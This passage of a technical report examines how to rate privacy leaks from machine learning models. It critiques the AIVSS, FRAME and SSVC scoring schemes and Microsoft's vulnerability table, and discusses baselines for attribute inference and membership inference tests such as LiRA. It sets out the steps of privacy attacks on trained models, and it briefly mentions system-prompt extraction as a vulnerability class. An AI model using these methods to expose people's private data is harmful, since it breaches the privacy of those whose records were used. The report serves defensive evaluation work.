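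There is a case for leaving the threshold open, because a level of certainty that would be alarming for a psychiatric record may be trivial for a shopping history. NIST also declined to set a general limit on acceptable risk. But an open threshold makes it hard for outside researchers to tell in advance whether their evidence will be sufficient, and they usually don't know how the company has classified its training data. The scope can change too. In 2023, Microsoft listed the extraction of a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, as a type of vulnerability, but its current rules exclude it. Anyone who adopts the table for their own organization should therefore write down a threshold and a date. Microsoft's wording doesn't help in choosing the threshold, which has to be based on measurements of the attack.

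### The first version of AIVSS

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* took a broader approach in its early version, with a single formula for all kinds of AI flaws. It combines a base score built from CVSS-style exploitability metrics, an AI-specific score and an impact score:

AI-specific score = product of nine factors × model complexity

AIVSS = (0.3 × base + 0.5 × AI-specific + 0.2 × impact) × temporal × mitigation

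The nine factors are model robustness, data sensitivity, ethical implications, decision criticality, adaptability, adversarial attack surface, lifecycle vulnerabilities, governance, and a group of threats to cloud-hosted language models. Each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst. Model complexity and mitigation each run from 1.0 to 1.5. Organizations can change the suggested weights.

Because the formula multiplies the factors, a single zero makes the whole AI-specific score zero. A hospital with flawless lifecycle security would score zero on that factor, so a leak from its model would lose the most heavily weighted part of its score, even though secure development and operations do little to stop a model's answers from revealing membership. High grades also produce a low score, since nine factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.13.

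A more basic fault is that, with the suggested weights, the formula rates every possible finding Low or None. OWASP describes the result as a score from 0 to 10, with Medium starting at 4.0. Even with the worst grade for every input, the base score is at most about 1.1, the AI-specific score 1.5 and the impact score 1. Applying the suggested weights and the highest mitigation multiplier gives a total of about 1.9.

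OWASP's worked example gets a score of 0.323, or Low, even though it describes a complex model with sensitive, barely protected data, high confidentiality impact and weak mitigation. The arithmetic is also wrong. The listed factors produce an AI-specific score of 0.056, not the printed 0.095, and a final score of about 0.23. The example also halves the attack complexity value to represent an easier attack, which lowers the score when it should raise it.

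The grading rubrics address the problem more directly, but they mostly grade defences. For data confidentiality, strong encryption and strict access controls earn a grade of 0.1 to 0.3, and highly sensitive data with little or no protection gets 0.7 to 1.0. A hospital that encrypts its patient files would do well on this measure even if its public model revealed whose records were in the training data. The lowest grade, 0, does require full anonymization, and differential privacy is one of the techniques suggested for it.

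OWASP has separate rubrics for membership inference and model inversion under adversarial attack surface. For membership inference, it suggests a score of 0.4 to 0.6 for a model with partial defences such as regularization. A rater who grades by the presence of a defence would give every regularized model the same score, although in Shokri and colleagues' tests the strength of the regularization determined whether the attack still worked or fell close to chance. The top range, 0.7 to 1.0, is for models where attackers can "easily" determine membership, but OWASP gives no accuracy threshold for this.

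The model inversion rubric refers to reconstructing training data and includes recovering faces as an example. NIST rejects this use of the term "model inversion". Attribute inference and property inference have no rubrics of their own.

### AIVSS 0.8 and the agent multiplier

OWASP has since rebuilt AIVSS around AI agents, systems that plan and act through external tools. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and no later version appears to have come out by early December. None of version 0.8's ten core risks is an inference attack on training data, but a rater could still use the formula to score one.

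The rater starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and grades the system on ten features: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. Each feature counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation is:

Agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

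AIVSS = (CVSS base + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to adjust it as organizations report their experience.

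Suppose the hospital model has a base score of 6.0, with published attack code and no mitigation. If the model is a simple classifier whose only relevant feature is opacity, the uplift is 4 × 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.39 and the final score is 6.4, or Medium. If the hospital builds the same classifier into an agent whose features add up to 7, the uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.72. The final score rises to 8.7, or High, even though the outsider still learns only that a patient was probably in the training set.

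The uplift makes sense for flaws like the one in OWASP's example, a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but far worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. An agent's long-term memory might also give an attacker more to infer from. But autonomy or access to tools doesn't make a membership claim more likely to be true.

The formula also reduces the influence of the CVSS base score, the only input that reflects what leaked. For the agent above, if two raters' base scores differ by two points, their final scores differ by only about 0.6. Applied literally, the formula gives a score of 6.8 even when the base score is 0, so a membership attack that does no better than guessing could be rated Medium because of the agent around the model.

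OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. A rise from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9.0 to 10.0. OWASP therefore advises users never to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. The advice is sound, but it conflicts with the AIVSS formula, which treats its inputs as measured quantities when it subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder by a sum of three-level grades. The advice still suggests reporting the verbal rating without the decimal score.

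### Scores based on expert judgement and published success rates

Two research projects from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev include information about how well attacks work. The earlier one, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021), lists membership inference, property inference and data reconstruction as separate threats and records the access each attack needs. For instance, shadow-model membership inference requires the model's scores and some knowledge of the training data.

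Bitton and colleagues group threats by their result, so stealing the training data through a conventional cyberattack falls in the same group as reconstructing it from the model. This avoids the overlap in Microsoft's categories but hides the difference in certainty between a stolen file and a reconstructed one. Their severity score uses the analytic hierarchy process, which turns expert judgements about the importance of different attributes into weights. They argue that a practical assessment has to include the attacker's capabilities and the attack's impact and performance.

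These scores apply to attack techniques, but a rater has to judge a particular finding. The same technique can fail against one model and succeed against another, as with Shokri and colleagues' shopping models. Bitton and colleagues account for an organization's circumstances separately, by adding machine learning attacks to a tool that maps how an intruder could move through the organization's network. This helps show whether an attacker can reach the model, but not how much the model leaks about each patient.

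The later project, by Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, produces a score from 0 to 10 for each possible attack on a given system. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, a chosen attacker and the harm that various attacks would do. The software then estimates how feasible each attack is and looks up success rates from published experiments on similar systems. For an attack with no physical version, such as membership inference, the calculation amounts to:

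Score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

With invented values of 0.8 for feasibility and 0.9 for impact, a 66% success rate gives a score of 4.8 and a 99% success rate gives 7.1. The score therefore changes gradually with certainty, which neither CVSS nor Microsoft's table allows. But a 50% success rate still gives 3.6. In a membership test with equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing would achieve the same 50%, so the score should be 0.

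The impact formula needs a correction. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with severity, but their printed equation multiplies together one minus the severity of each effect. An effect with a severity of 0.9 would have an impact of 0.1, and the 4.8 above would fall to 0.5. They probably meant to subtract the product from one, as this report does.

The success rates were also measured on other systems. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract them from research papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. More than 80% of the records concern attacks on integrity, so there is comparatively little evidence about privacy. A hospital that has tested its own model should use that result in preference to these rates.

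In an evaluation on six real systems, three specialists gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They saw the rankings before judging them, which may have encouraged agreement. The main case study was a system for scoring product reviews, and none of its top five attacks targeted training data, so the high marks are weak evidence of how well the method rates membership inference.

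FRAME also measures risk more than severity, since feasibility depends on a particular attacker and deployment. The software rescales feasibility across all the attacks it considers, so a hospital can use a score of 4.8 to rank threats to one model but shouldn't compare it with a 4.8 for a different model.

### Decision trees instead of scores

OWASP is also working on a companion to AIVSS based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC replaces the numerical score with a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions determine how urgently to act. One question is whether the technical impact is partial or total. A single membership claim and an exact copy of one patient's record both count as partial, so this question doesn't distinguish between them.

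SSVC does consider harm to the public directly. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four vulnerability scoring systems, reproduces a table that combines this harm with the importance of the affected system to an organization's mission:

| Importance to the mission | Minimal public harm | Material public harm | Irreversible public harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
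| Support | Medium | Medium | High |
| Essential | High | High | High |

The table rates a leak of trivial shopping data differently from a leak of diagnoses only when the system isn't essential. If a shop depends on its recommendation model, the combined impact is High even when the leak harms nobody. That may be sensible for deciding how quickly to fix a flaw that could shut the model down, but an inference attack leaves it running. A rater using SSVC for these attacks should therefore record the public harm separately.

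Of these schemes, Microsoft's table is the best starting point for rating a single finding, because it names the inference and gives a repeatable rating once the organization has set a threshold. None of the schemes requires a measured baseline for every inference, so the rater has to supply one.

| Scheme | What does the attacker infer? | How surely? | How far beyond the baseline? | With what harm to people? |
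|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, except for a typical member of a class | Pass or fail, with no numerical threshold | Only in the examples for reconstruction and property inference | Indirectly, through the data class |
| AIVSS, early version | Partly, with rubrics for membership inference and model inversion | Loosely, and mostly through defences | No | Partly, through confidentiality and societal impact |
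| AIVSS 0.8 | No | No | No | Only as far as the CVSS base score does |
| Bitton and colleagues | Yes, by type of threat | Through the technique's general performance | No, because the score belongs to a technique | Only as a general loss of privacy |
| FRAME | Yes, by type of attack | Yes, through published success rates | No | Through the system owner's estimate |
| SSVC | No | No | No | Yes, in three broad levels |

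## Subtracting what could be guessed without the model

A rater needs a baseline because a correct inference is not always a leak. Suppose researchers study thousands of patients and find that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who knows that Mr. S smokes can then infer that his risk is raised. The inference would be just as sound if Mr. S had refused to take part or had been born after the study ended.

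*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) is a reply by ten specialists in privacy and cryptography to a working paper by Kenny and colleagues about the US Census Bureau's plan to add random noise to its published figures. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the noisy figures as with the older ones, so Kenny and colleagues doubted that the noise would protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues answer that the predictor captured only how names and neighbourhoods relate to ethnicity across a population, and that calling such a prediction a breach would define science as a privacy attack. A voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction, which would be odd if the prediction came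 from the voter's own census form.

Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, looks at the same kind of inference from the attacker's side. He added noise to the counts from a survey of about 30,000 adults to hide each person's contribution, then built a simple classifier from the noisy counts. It predicted people's occupation or marital status from details such as education and working hours, and was about as accurate for people he had kept out of the data as for those in it. Accuracy on its most confident predictions reached 85% in some tests.

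Cormode calls this a disclosure under Dalenius's definition. A release discloses something if it lets anyone determine a person's private value more accurately than they could without it, whether or not that person took part. He adds that no attacker would pay for a multi-million-dollar genetic study, but anyone can build a classifier from its published statistics for free.

The two sides disagree mostly about what to call the inference, not about what happens. Dalenius's definition is too strict for rating flaws because, as Shokri and colleagues point out, no useful model can satisfy it. Under that definition, the smoking study would count as a disclosure about every smoker. But Cormode is right that the distinction doesn't help a person whose secret is revealed, and a rater still has to weigh that harm separately. The distinction matters most for the remedy, because deleting a patient's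 record can't stop an inference that didn't depend on it.

### Three baselines

How much of an attack's success counts as leakage depends on the comparison. In an invented example, an attack on the hospital model guesses whether a patient has diabetes and is correct for 85% of the patients in the training set. Since 80% of them don't have diabetes, anyone could score 80% by always guessing "no". For each patient tested, the hospital trains a copy of the model without that patient's record, and the attack on those copies scores 84%. The hospital then trains a model on different patients from the same region, and the attack on that model scores 83%.

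| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Gain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 5 points | What does the attacker gain from the model? |
| A model trained on other data from the same population | 83% | 2 points | What does this training set reveal beyond general facts about the population? |
| The model trained without the person's record | 84% | 1 point | What does this person's own record add? |

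Only one of the five points comes from the patient's record. Three come from facts about the region's population, which any similar model would reveal. The last comes from the other people in this training set, who may include a sibling with the same condition.

Microsoft requires that the attacker needed the model to make the inference. This compares what the attacker could infer with and without the model, so an inference about the whole population could meet the requirement. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits only how much a person's own record adds to what an attacker can infer.

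A one-point gain is also hard to measure. If the hospital tests 1,000 patients inside the training set and 1,000 outside it, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. An average gain of one point could mean that every patient is slightly easier to guess, or that the model fully exposes one patient in a hundred.

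Training a new model for every patient is rarely practical. Yeom and colleagues introduced a version that needs less computation, which runs the attack on people inside and outside the training set and takes the difference between the two results. This works if the two groups are otherwise alike. The evaluator also has to keep all of a person's records in the same group, because a second hospital stay would carry much of the same information as the first.

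### How a weak baseline exaggerates the leak

*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that infers the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. If 98% of construction workers are men, anyone who knows a person's occupation can do equally well by guessing "male". The attack looks like a serious breach if the baseline is instead 50%, from the overall split between men and women. A fair no-model baseline therefore has to use everything the attacker already knows about the person.

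They describe how this problem affected the Census Bureau's own tests of its 2010 figures. In 2019 Abowd reported that an attack on the published tables had correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population. Ruggles and Van Riper then achieved similar results by assigning characteristics at random from national statistics. Abowd also reported success at inferring people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and census block, but Francis showed that guessing the majority group in each block did better.

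In its 2023 revision, the Bureau excluded everyone who belonged to their block's majority. Among the rest, it could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for nearly a million people, or 0.3% of the population. The better baseline removed most of the apparent leak, but the people still exposed were those for whom a neighbourhood average would be wrong.

### The warfarin study

The best-known dispute over a baseline concerns the 2014 warfarin study. Fredrikson and colleagues used warfarin patients' records from 21 sites in nine countries. They held back 853 patients and fitted a linear model to the other 2,644 to predict each patient's stable dose, the amount that keeps clotting at the right level.

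The attacker wanted to know which of three possible genotypes a patient had for VKORC1, a gene that affects the dose. The attacker could query the model and knew the patient's stable dose, how common each characteristic was, and how large the model's errors tended to be. In one version of the test, the attacker also knew basic demographics such as age and race. In the other, the attacker knew everything in the record except the two genes in the study. The attack ran each possible genotype through the model, checked how closely the predicted dose matched the real one, and gave extra weight to common genotypes.

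The attack was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. For the other gene, CYP2C9, it was no more accurate than the baseline of about 75%.

An attacker could probably have beaten the 36% by guessing from demographics, because that figure ignores everything known about the individual patient. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a regression to predict VKORC1 directly from the patient data, without the dosing model, and it was about 5 points more accurate than the attack. An outsider with comparable records from other patients might therefore have gained nothing from the dosing model.

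The other comparison is with the 853 patients held out of the training set. The attack was about 3 points more accurate on patients in the training set, so roughly 19 of the 22 points would have remained if the patient had never been in the data. Shokri and colleagues conclude that the study mainly measured a scientific fact about genes and doses that holds for all patients. They add that an attacker can't see the small extra accuracy for members without already knowing who the members are. Francis and Wagner go further and say that Fredrikson and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion about the model's privacy risk.

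Fredrikson and colleagues reported the gap as a leak about the training patients in particular, and found that it persisted across 100 cross-validation runs, so Francis and Wagner are a little harsh in saying that the study missed the significance of the held-out patients. The study did give more prominence to the 22 points than to the 3, which may have been a mistake.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) offers a third reading, in which the study shows a leak of the model's input during use. This fits the numbers well. The dose reveals information about the patient, and the model helps the attacker interpret it. On this reading, the attack exposes every warfarin patient whose dose an attacker can find out, including those who start treatment years after the hospital trained the model. Simon Lin, one of the study's co-authors, raised a related problem in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers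 Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, asking whether somebody who wants to make their genetic data public should first get a sibling's consent.

A developer can't easily remove the population part of the inference, because the model needs the link between gene and dose to be useful. Fredrikson and colleagues added enough noise to cut the attack's gain to about 5 points. In simulated trials, models with that much noise or somewhat less raised the risk of death or other serious harm by up to 26% compared with current practice.

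A rater looking only at the training data should therefore use the 3-point figure. The 22-point figure belongs in a separate note on how publishing the model affects warfarin patients in general, and it is probably too high.

### An attacker with similar data but no model

Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested the no-model baseline more thoroughly in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* In statistics, imputation means filling in a missing value from the known ones. They gave an attacker complete records from other people, trained a neural network on them to fill in the missing field, and checked whether access to the target model improved the guesses.

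The experiment used 925,128 Texas hospital records from the same public source as Shokri and colleagues. The target model, trained on 50,000 of them, again predicted a patient's procedure, and the attacker tried to infer whether the patient was Hispanic. Always answering "no" was right 72% of the time. Three attacks, two of them from earlier papers, did worse than that, scoring between 58% and 64%. The best attack reached 74%, but it included imputation, which scored 72% by itself.

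Average accuracy is a poor measure of how an attack performs on a minority group, so Jayaraman and Evans then had the attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training set. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time. The table gives the share of correct picks.

| What the attacker has | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other records only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
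| Other records and the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Other records and the model's weights | 64% | 51% | 50% |

For an attacker with 5,000 records, any gain from the model was within the margin of error. The model's answers were of little use even to an attacker with fewer records, and without imputation they were no better than random picks.

Access to the weights did help when the attacker had little data. In this new attack, the attacker finds the ten neurons whose activity best tracks ethnicity in the records they already have, then looks for patients who strongly activate those neurons. With 500 records, another way of combining the weights with imputation was right 62% of the time, the same as imputation alone with 5,000.

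The gain was larger still in a test on US census data, where the attacker was looking for Asian respondents. With 500 records from the least populated areas, which didn't match the training data, guesses from imputation were right 46% of the time, and guesses using the model's weights were right 85% of the time.

The result for 50 records needs a correction, however. Imputation scored 24% there, below the 28% from random picks, so a sensible attacker would have abandoned it. Measured against random picks, the weights added 22 points rather than 26.

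### Whether the weights exposed individual records

Jayaraman and Evans also looked for Hispanic patients who could be identified from the model's weights but not by imputation. They found an average of 38.6 per run, removed them from the training data and trained the model again. An average of 23.4 were still exposed, although the new model had never processed their records, and another 10.8 patients were newly exposed. Some of the drop from 38.6 to 23.4 is probably an effect of retraining, since retraining also exposed new patients. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the weights revealed patterns in the population rather than individual records.

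In a further test, the model was trained with differential privacy and the attack that used only the weights was repeated. When the attacker had 5,000 records, 49% of the attack's picks were right inside the training set and 48% outside it. Yet for an attacker with 50 records, the same kind of attack beat imputation by 22 points. A rater would dismiss the finding if the baseline were non-members, but take it seriously if the baseline were imputation.

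Francis and Wagner would agree with the first rater. They set the baseline at the best prediction anyone could make from the complete original data without the target's record, regardless of what real attackers know. This isolates what the person's record contributes and avoids speculation about attackers. But if only the hospital has data on a rare disease, a model that reveals how to recognize people who have it would show no gain over this baseline. Jayaraman and Evans set the baseline according to what the attacker actually has, which is better for judging whether to publish a model.

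The two results also have different remedies. Jayaraman and Evans point out that people can protect themselves from a leak about their own record by withholding the record. To protect against an inference about the population, the developer has to restrict access to the model or limit what it reveals.

### Newer evidence on attribute inference

Several 2026 papers treat the baseline as part of the test. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states that a result should measure the extra signal an attacker gets, because population frequencies or ordinary imputation may be enough to guess some sensitive attributes. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) applies the idea to synthetic data, artificial data that imitates a real data set. The evaluators run the attack on the synthetic data and on a separate auxiliary data set, then count the fields for which the synthetic data gives better guesses.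 This is close to the comparison with other data from the same population. A rater would also need the size of each gain, because the count treats small and large gains alike.

Some attacks still show leakage after a good baseline is subtracted. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) tests an attack in a way that separates leakage about individuals from inferences about the population. The attack recovered secret attributes that population knowledge alone could not have revealed, because the person's record was in the original data.

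Models that explain their predictions may also reveal more than the black-box results above suggest. A typical explanation shows how much each input influenced the prediction. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a different survey from the *SoK* on privacy-enhancing technologies, reports experiments by Duddu and Boutet on four data sets and four families of models. Explanations alone revealed attributes such as race and sex better than predictions did. According to the survey, explanations can differ between groups even when the developer has removed the sensitive attribute from the data, because other fields act as proxies for it. But beating another attack doesn't show that an attack beats a baseline, and the survey calls for comparisons with the most common class and with guesses from proxy fields. A hospital that returns explanations should run its own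 test with both baselines.

### Stating the size of the gain

Subtraction treats a rise from 10% to 30% as equal to a rise from 75% to 95%. Francis and Wagner consider the second much worse, because it removes most of the attacker's remaining doubt. They prefer a relative gain. For an attacker who guesses about everyone, it is approximately:

Relative gain = (attack accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

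This gives 0.22 for the rise from 10% to 30% and 0.80 for the rise from 75% to 95%. In the diabetes example, the gain over always guessing "no" is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, and the gain from the patient's own record is 1 ÷ 16 = 0.06. The measure is unstable near certainty, since a rise from 99% to 99.9% scores 0.90 but could easily be measurement error.

Francis and Wagner suggest that a data release is safe if the relative gain is below 0.5, and that anything higher needs a closer look. They call this threshold conservative, but a release would pass even if an attack raised the chance of a correct guess from 5% to 52%. They reason that 52% is barely better than a coin toss. For a stigmatizing diagnosis, though, a tenfold rise could be enough for an employer or insurer to act on, so a hospital should consider what an attacker would infer before adopting the threshold.

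They also object to measuring accuracy over everyone, because an attacker can choose to guess only when the evidence is strong. Their method ranks the guesses by confidence and compares the attack with the baseline at several cut-offs. In tests on moderately anonymized tables, this change and a stronger baseline together moved more than a quarter of the attacks from safe under the older method to risky. The tests didn't involve trained models, but the hospital has the same problem. If its one-point average gain comes from a few patients about whom the attack is nearly certain, the rater needs to report the gain for that group separately.

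## Measuring confidence in a claim of membership

To find the patients about whom an attack is nearly certain, a rater needs a test that weighs the evidence for each record separately. These tests are most developed for membership inference. The baseline is the attacker's prior, which is how probable the attacker thinks it is, before seeing the model's answer, that a record was in the training data. The test should measure how far the answer moves that probability.

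### From one threshold to a test for every record

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) set up the attack as a game in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. An evaluator trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker has to say which it is. In statistical terms, the attacker is testing the hypothesis that the training data included the record against the hypothesis that it did not.

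The loss-threshold attack by Yeom and colleagues uses one cut-off for all records, which works badly because some records are easier to predict than others. A hospital model will probably predict a hip replacement for an elderly patient with a broken hip whether or not that patient was in the training data, so the loss is low either way. A patient with a rare combination of conditions may have a high loss unless the model trained on that very record. Shokri and colleagues allowed for part of this by training a separate attack classifier for each class the model can predict. Carlini and colleagues calibrated the test to each individual record. Their likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, has five steps:

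1. Choose a score. LiRA takes the model's confidence *p* in the correct answer and rescales it to log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve.
2. Train reference models (another name for shadow models) on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the models trained with the record and another to the scores from the rest.
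4. Query the target model and divide the height of the "with" curve at its score by the height of the "without" curve. The result is the likelihood ratio.
5. Claim membership if the ratio is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false claims but misses more members.

Suppose that reference models trained without a certain patient's record typically give the correct procedure 50% confidence, and those trained with it typically give 88%. On the rescaled score these are 0 and 2. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the hospital's model gives 88%, this confidence is about 7.4 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. This number is the likelihood ratio. For the patient with the broken hip, the reference models might give 97% in both cases. The ratio would then be close to 1, so the hospital model's confidence would be almost no evidence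 of membership, although a single loss threshold would flag this patient first.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, at a given false positive rate, no test can find more members than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, since it reduces the whole model to one score and assumes the scores are normally distributed. But its calibration still helps a great deal, as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also concludes.

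Training the reference models takes substantial computing time. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for most of their data sets, which was feasible because a small image classifier took six minutes to train and because the same reference models can be used to test every record if each record appears in half of the training sets. An "offline" version requires less computation. It trains reference models only on data that excludes the record, then checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a non-member.

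### Why average accuracy misleads

Most early papers reported balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show that an attack can beat chance on this measure because it recognizes non-members well, even if it is practically useless for identifying members. They trained a model on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and kept the other half as non-members. The loss-threshold attack was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should be surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members, it was right every time.

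One recommended measure is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The attack by Long and colleagues infers membership with confidence only for unusual records.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues, one loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues, shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% |
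| Long and colleagues, unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues, LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Long and colleagues has the lowest accuracy of the four, barely better than a coin toss, but it ranks second when the attacks are compared at a low false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues also give a more extreme, hypothetical example in which one attack identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but against a training set of 10,000 patients, the first would expose ten people with certainty and the second would expose nobody.

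Two other common summaries, the AUC and the attack's advantage, have the same weakness. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The attack that exposes ten patients has an AUC of only about 0.51. *Better Membership Inference Privacy Measurement through Discrepancy* (Wu, Huang and Chaudhuri, 2024) defines advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It cites a result by Yeom and colleagues that ties the advantage of a loss-based attack to the gap between training and test loss, which makes advantage convenient for comparing models. But an attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 20 points, while one that flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members has an advantage of 9.9 points. A claim from the second attack is far more credible, because credibility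 depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference.

Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is now standard. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) connects this measure with European data protection law, whose test is whether singling a person out is "reasonably likely". *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) says that membership attacks are also a routine check before a model leaves a secure research facility. Preen and Smith ran their experiments with software built for such audits, used 64 reference models, and reported the AUC and the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate.

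### From error rates to a probability

The two rates don't yet give the probability that a particular claim is true. Suppose a share π of the records an attacker might test are members. The attack flags a share TPR of those, so correct claims make up π × TPR of all the records. False claims make up (1 − π) × FPR. The probability that a flagged record is a member is therefore:

Posterior = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

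When an attack labels a record a member, the posterior odds of membership equal the prior odds multiplied by the attack's true positive rate (TPR) divided by its false positive rate (FPR). An attack with a 10% TPR and a 0.1% FPR multiplies the odds by 100. An attack with a 60% TPR and a 40% FPR multiplies them by 1.5.

| Prior | Posterior with 10% true and 0.1% false positives | Posterior with 60% true and 40% false positives |
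|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 60% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.015% |

Suppose 10,000 people from a region of one million are in the hospital's training data. An attacker who has everyone's records and tests them all with the stronger attack flags 1,000 of the 10,000 members and 990 of the 990,000 non-members, so about half of the claims are wrong. In a country of 100 million, the same attack would flag the same 1,000 members and almost 100,000 other people. But an employer in a town with two hospitals who knows that an employee had surgery last spring may start with a prior near 50% and end up 99% sure if the attack flags that employee.

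The Texas attack was right in 65.7% of its claims on a balanced test, so a claim multiplied the odds of membership by about 1.9. By the same arithmetic, about 2% of its claims would be correct with a prior of 1%. If a procedure were right in 85% of its claims on a balanced test, about 5% would be correct with that prior.

This is a problem for any rule that requires "sufficient confidence", like the one in Microsoft's table. Confidence in a membership claim depends on the prior as well as the attack. If an organization sets its threshold at 80%, the stronger attack passes with a prior of 50% and fails with a prior of 1%, even against the same model. An attack that finds 10% of members can reach 80% confidence with a false positive rate of up to 2.5% if the prior is 50%, but only about 0.025% if the prior is 1%. The organization therefore has to record a prior next to the threshold, based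 on what a realistic attacker already knows. It could also set the threshold as a ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the prior, and state separately which priors are plausible.

A posterior below the threshold can still matter. A rise from 1% to 50% is a weak basis for concluding that a given person was a patient, but it gives a blackmailer or an insurer a much shorter list of people to investigate.

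### What happens to the rates in practice

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack under conditions closer to ordinary use, first changing the target model. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. It found 2.7% after they trained the model with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the photographs, and 0.5% when they also started from a network pretrained on a large general image collection. The model's accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then to 97.0%, though part of the last gain probably comes from a different network design. Leakage therefore fell here without a loss of accuracy, whereas the strongest regularization on Shokri and colleagues' hospital model had made it less accurate.

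Jebreel and Sánchez then changed how the attacker chooses the threshold. Many evaluations set it using the target model's scores on records whose membership the tester already knows. A real attacker can't do this and has to set the threshold on the reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% on the less overfitted model. With thresholds from the target model, the attack made no false claims, so its precision was 100% with any prior. With thresholds from the reference models, the false positive rate averaged 0.033%. Precision fell to 91% for a prior of 10% and to 67% for a prior of 1%, with a standard deviation of 35 points between target models in the second case. Perfect precision in a report may therefore result only from the tester using known membership to choose the threshold.

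The offline version of LiRA, which needs less compute, did much worse in their tests. Even on the original, overfitted model, it found only 3.3% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 10.3% for the full version. Carlini and colleagues had found that the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members. A rater who reads that a model "resisted LiRA" should check which version the tester ran.

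### Test sets that give the answer away

Early attacks on large language models looked impressive largely because of how researchers had built the test sets. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers used dates to decide which texts to count as members. The WikiMIA benchmark labels Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. An article's words can reveal which group it belongs to, since an article about a referendum in February 2023 can't have been written before 2017. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, report that Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without any access to a language model. It identified 94.7% of the articles labelled as members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best published attack on the same benchmark.

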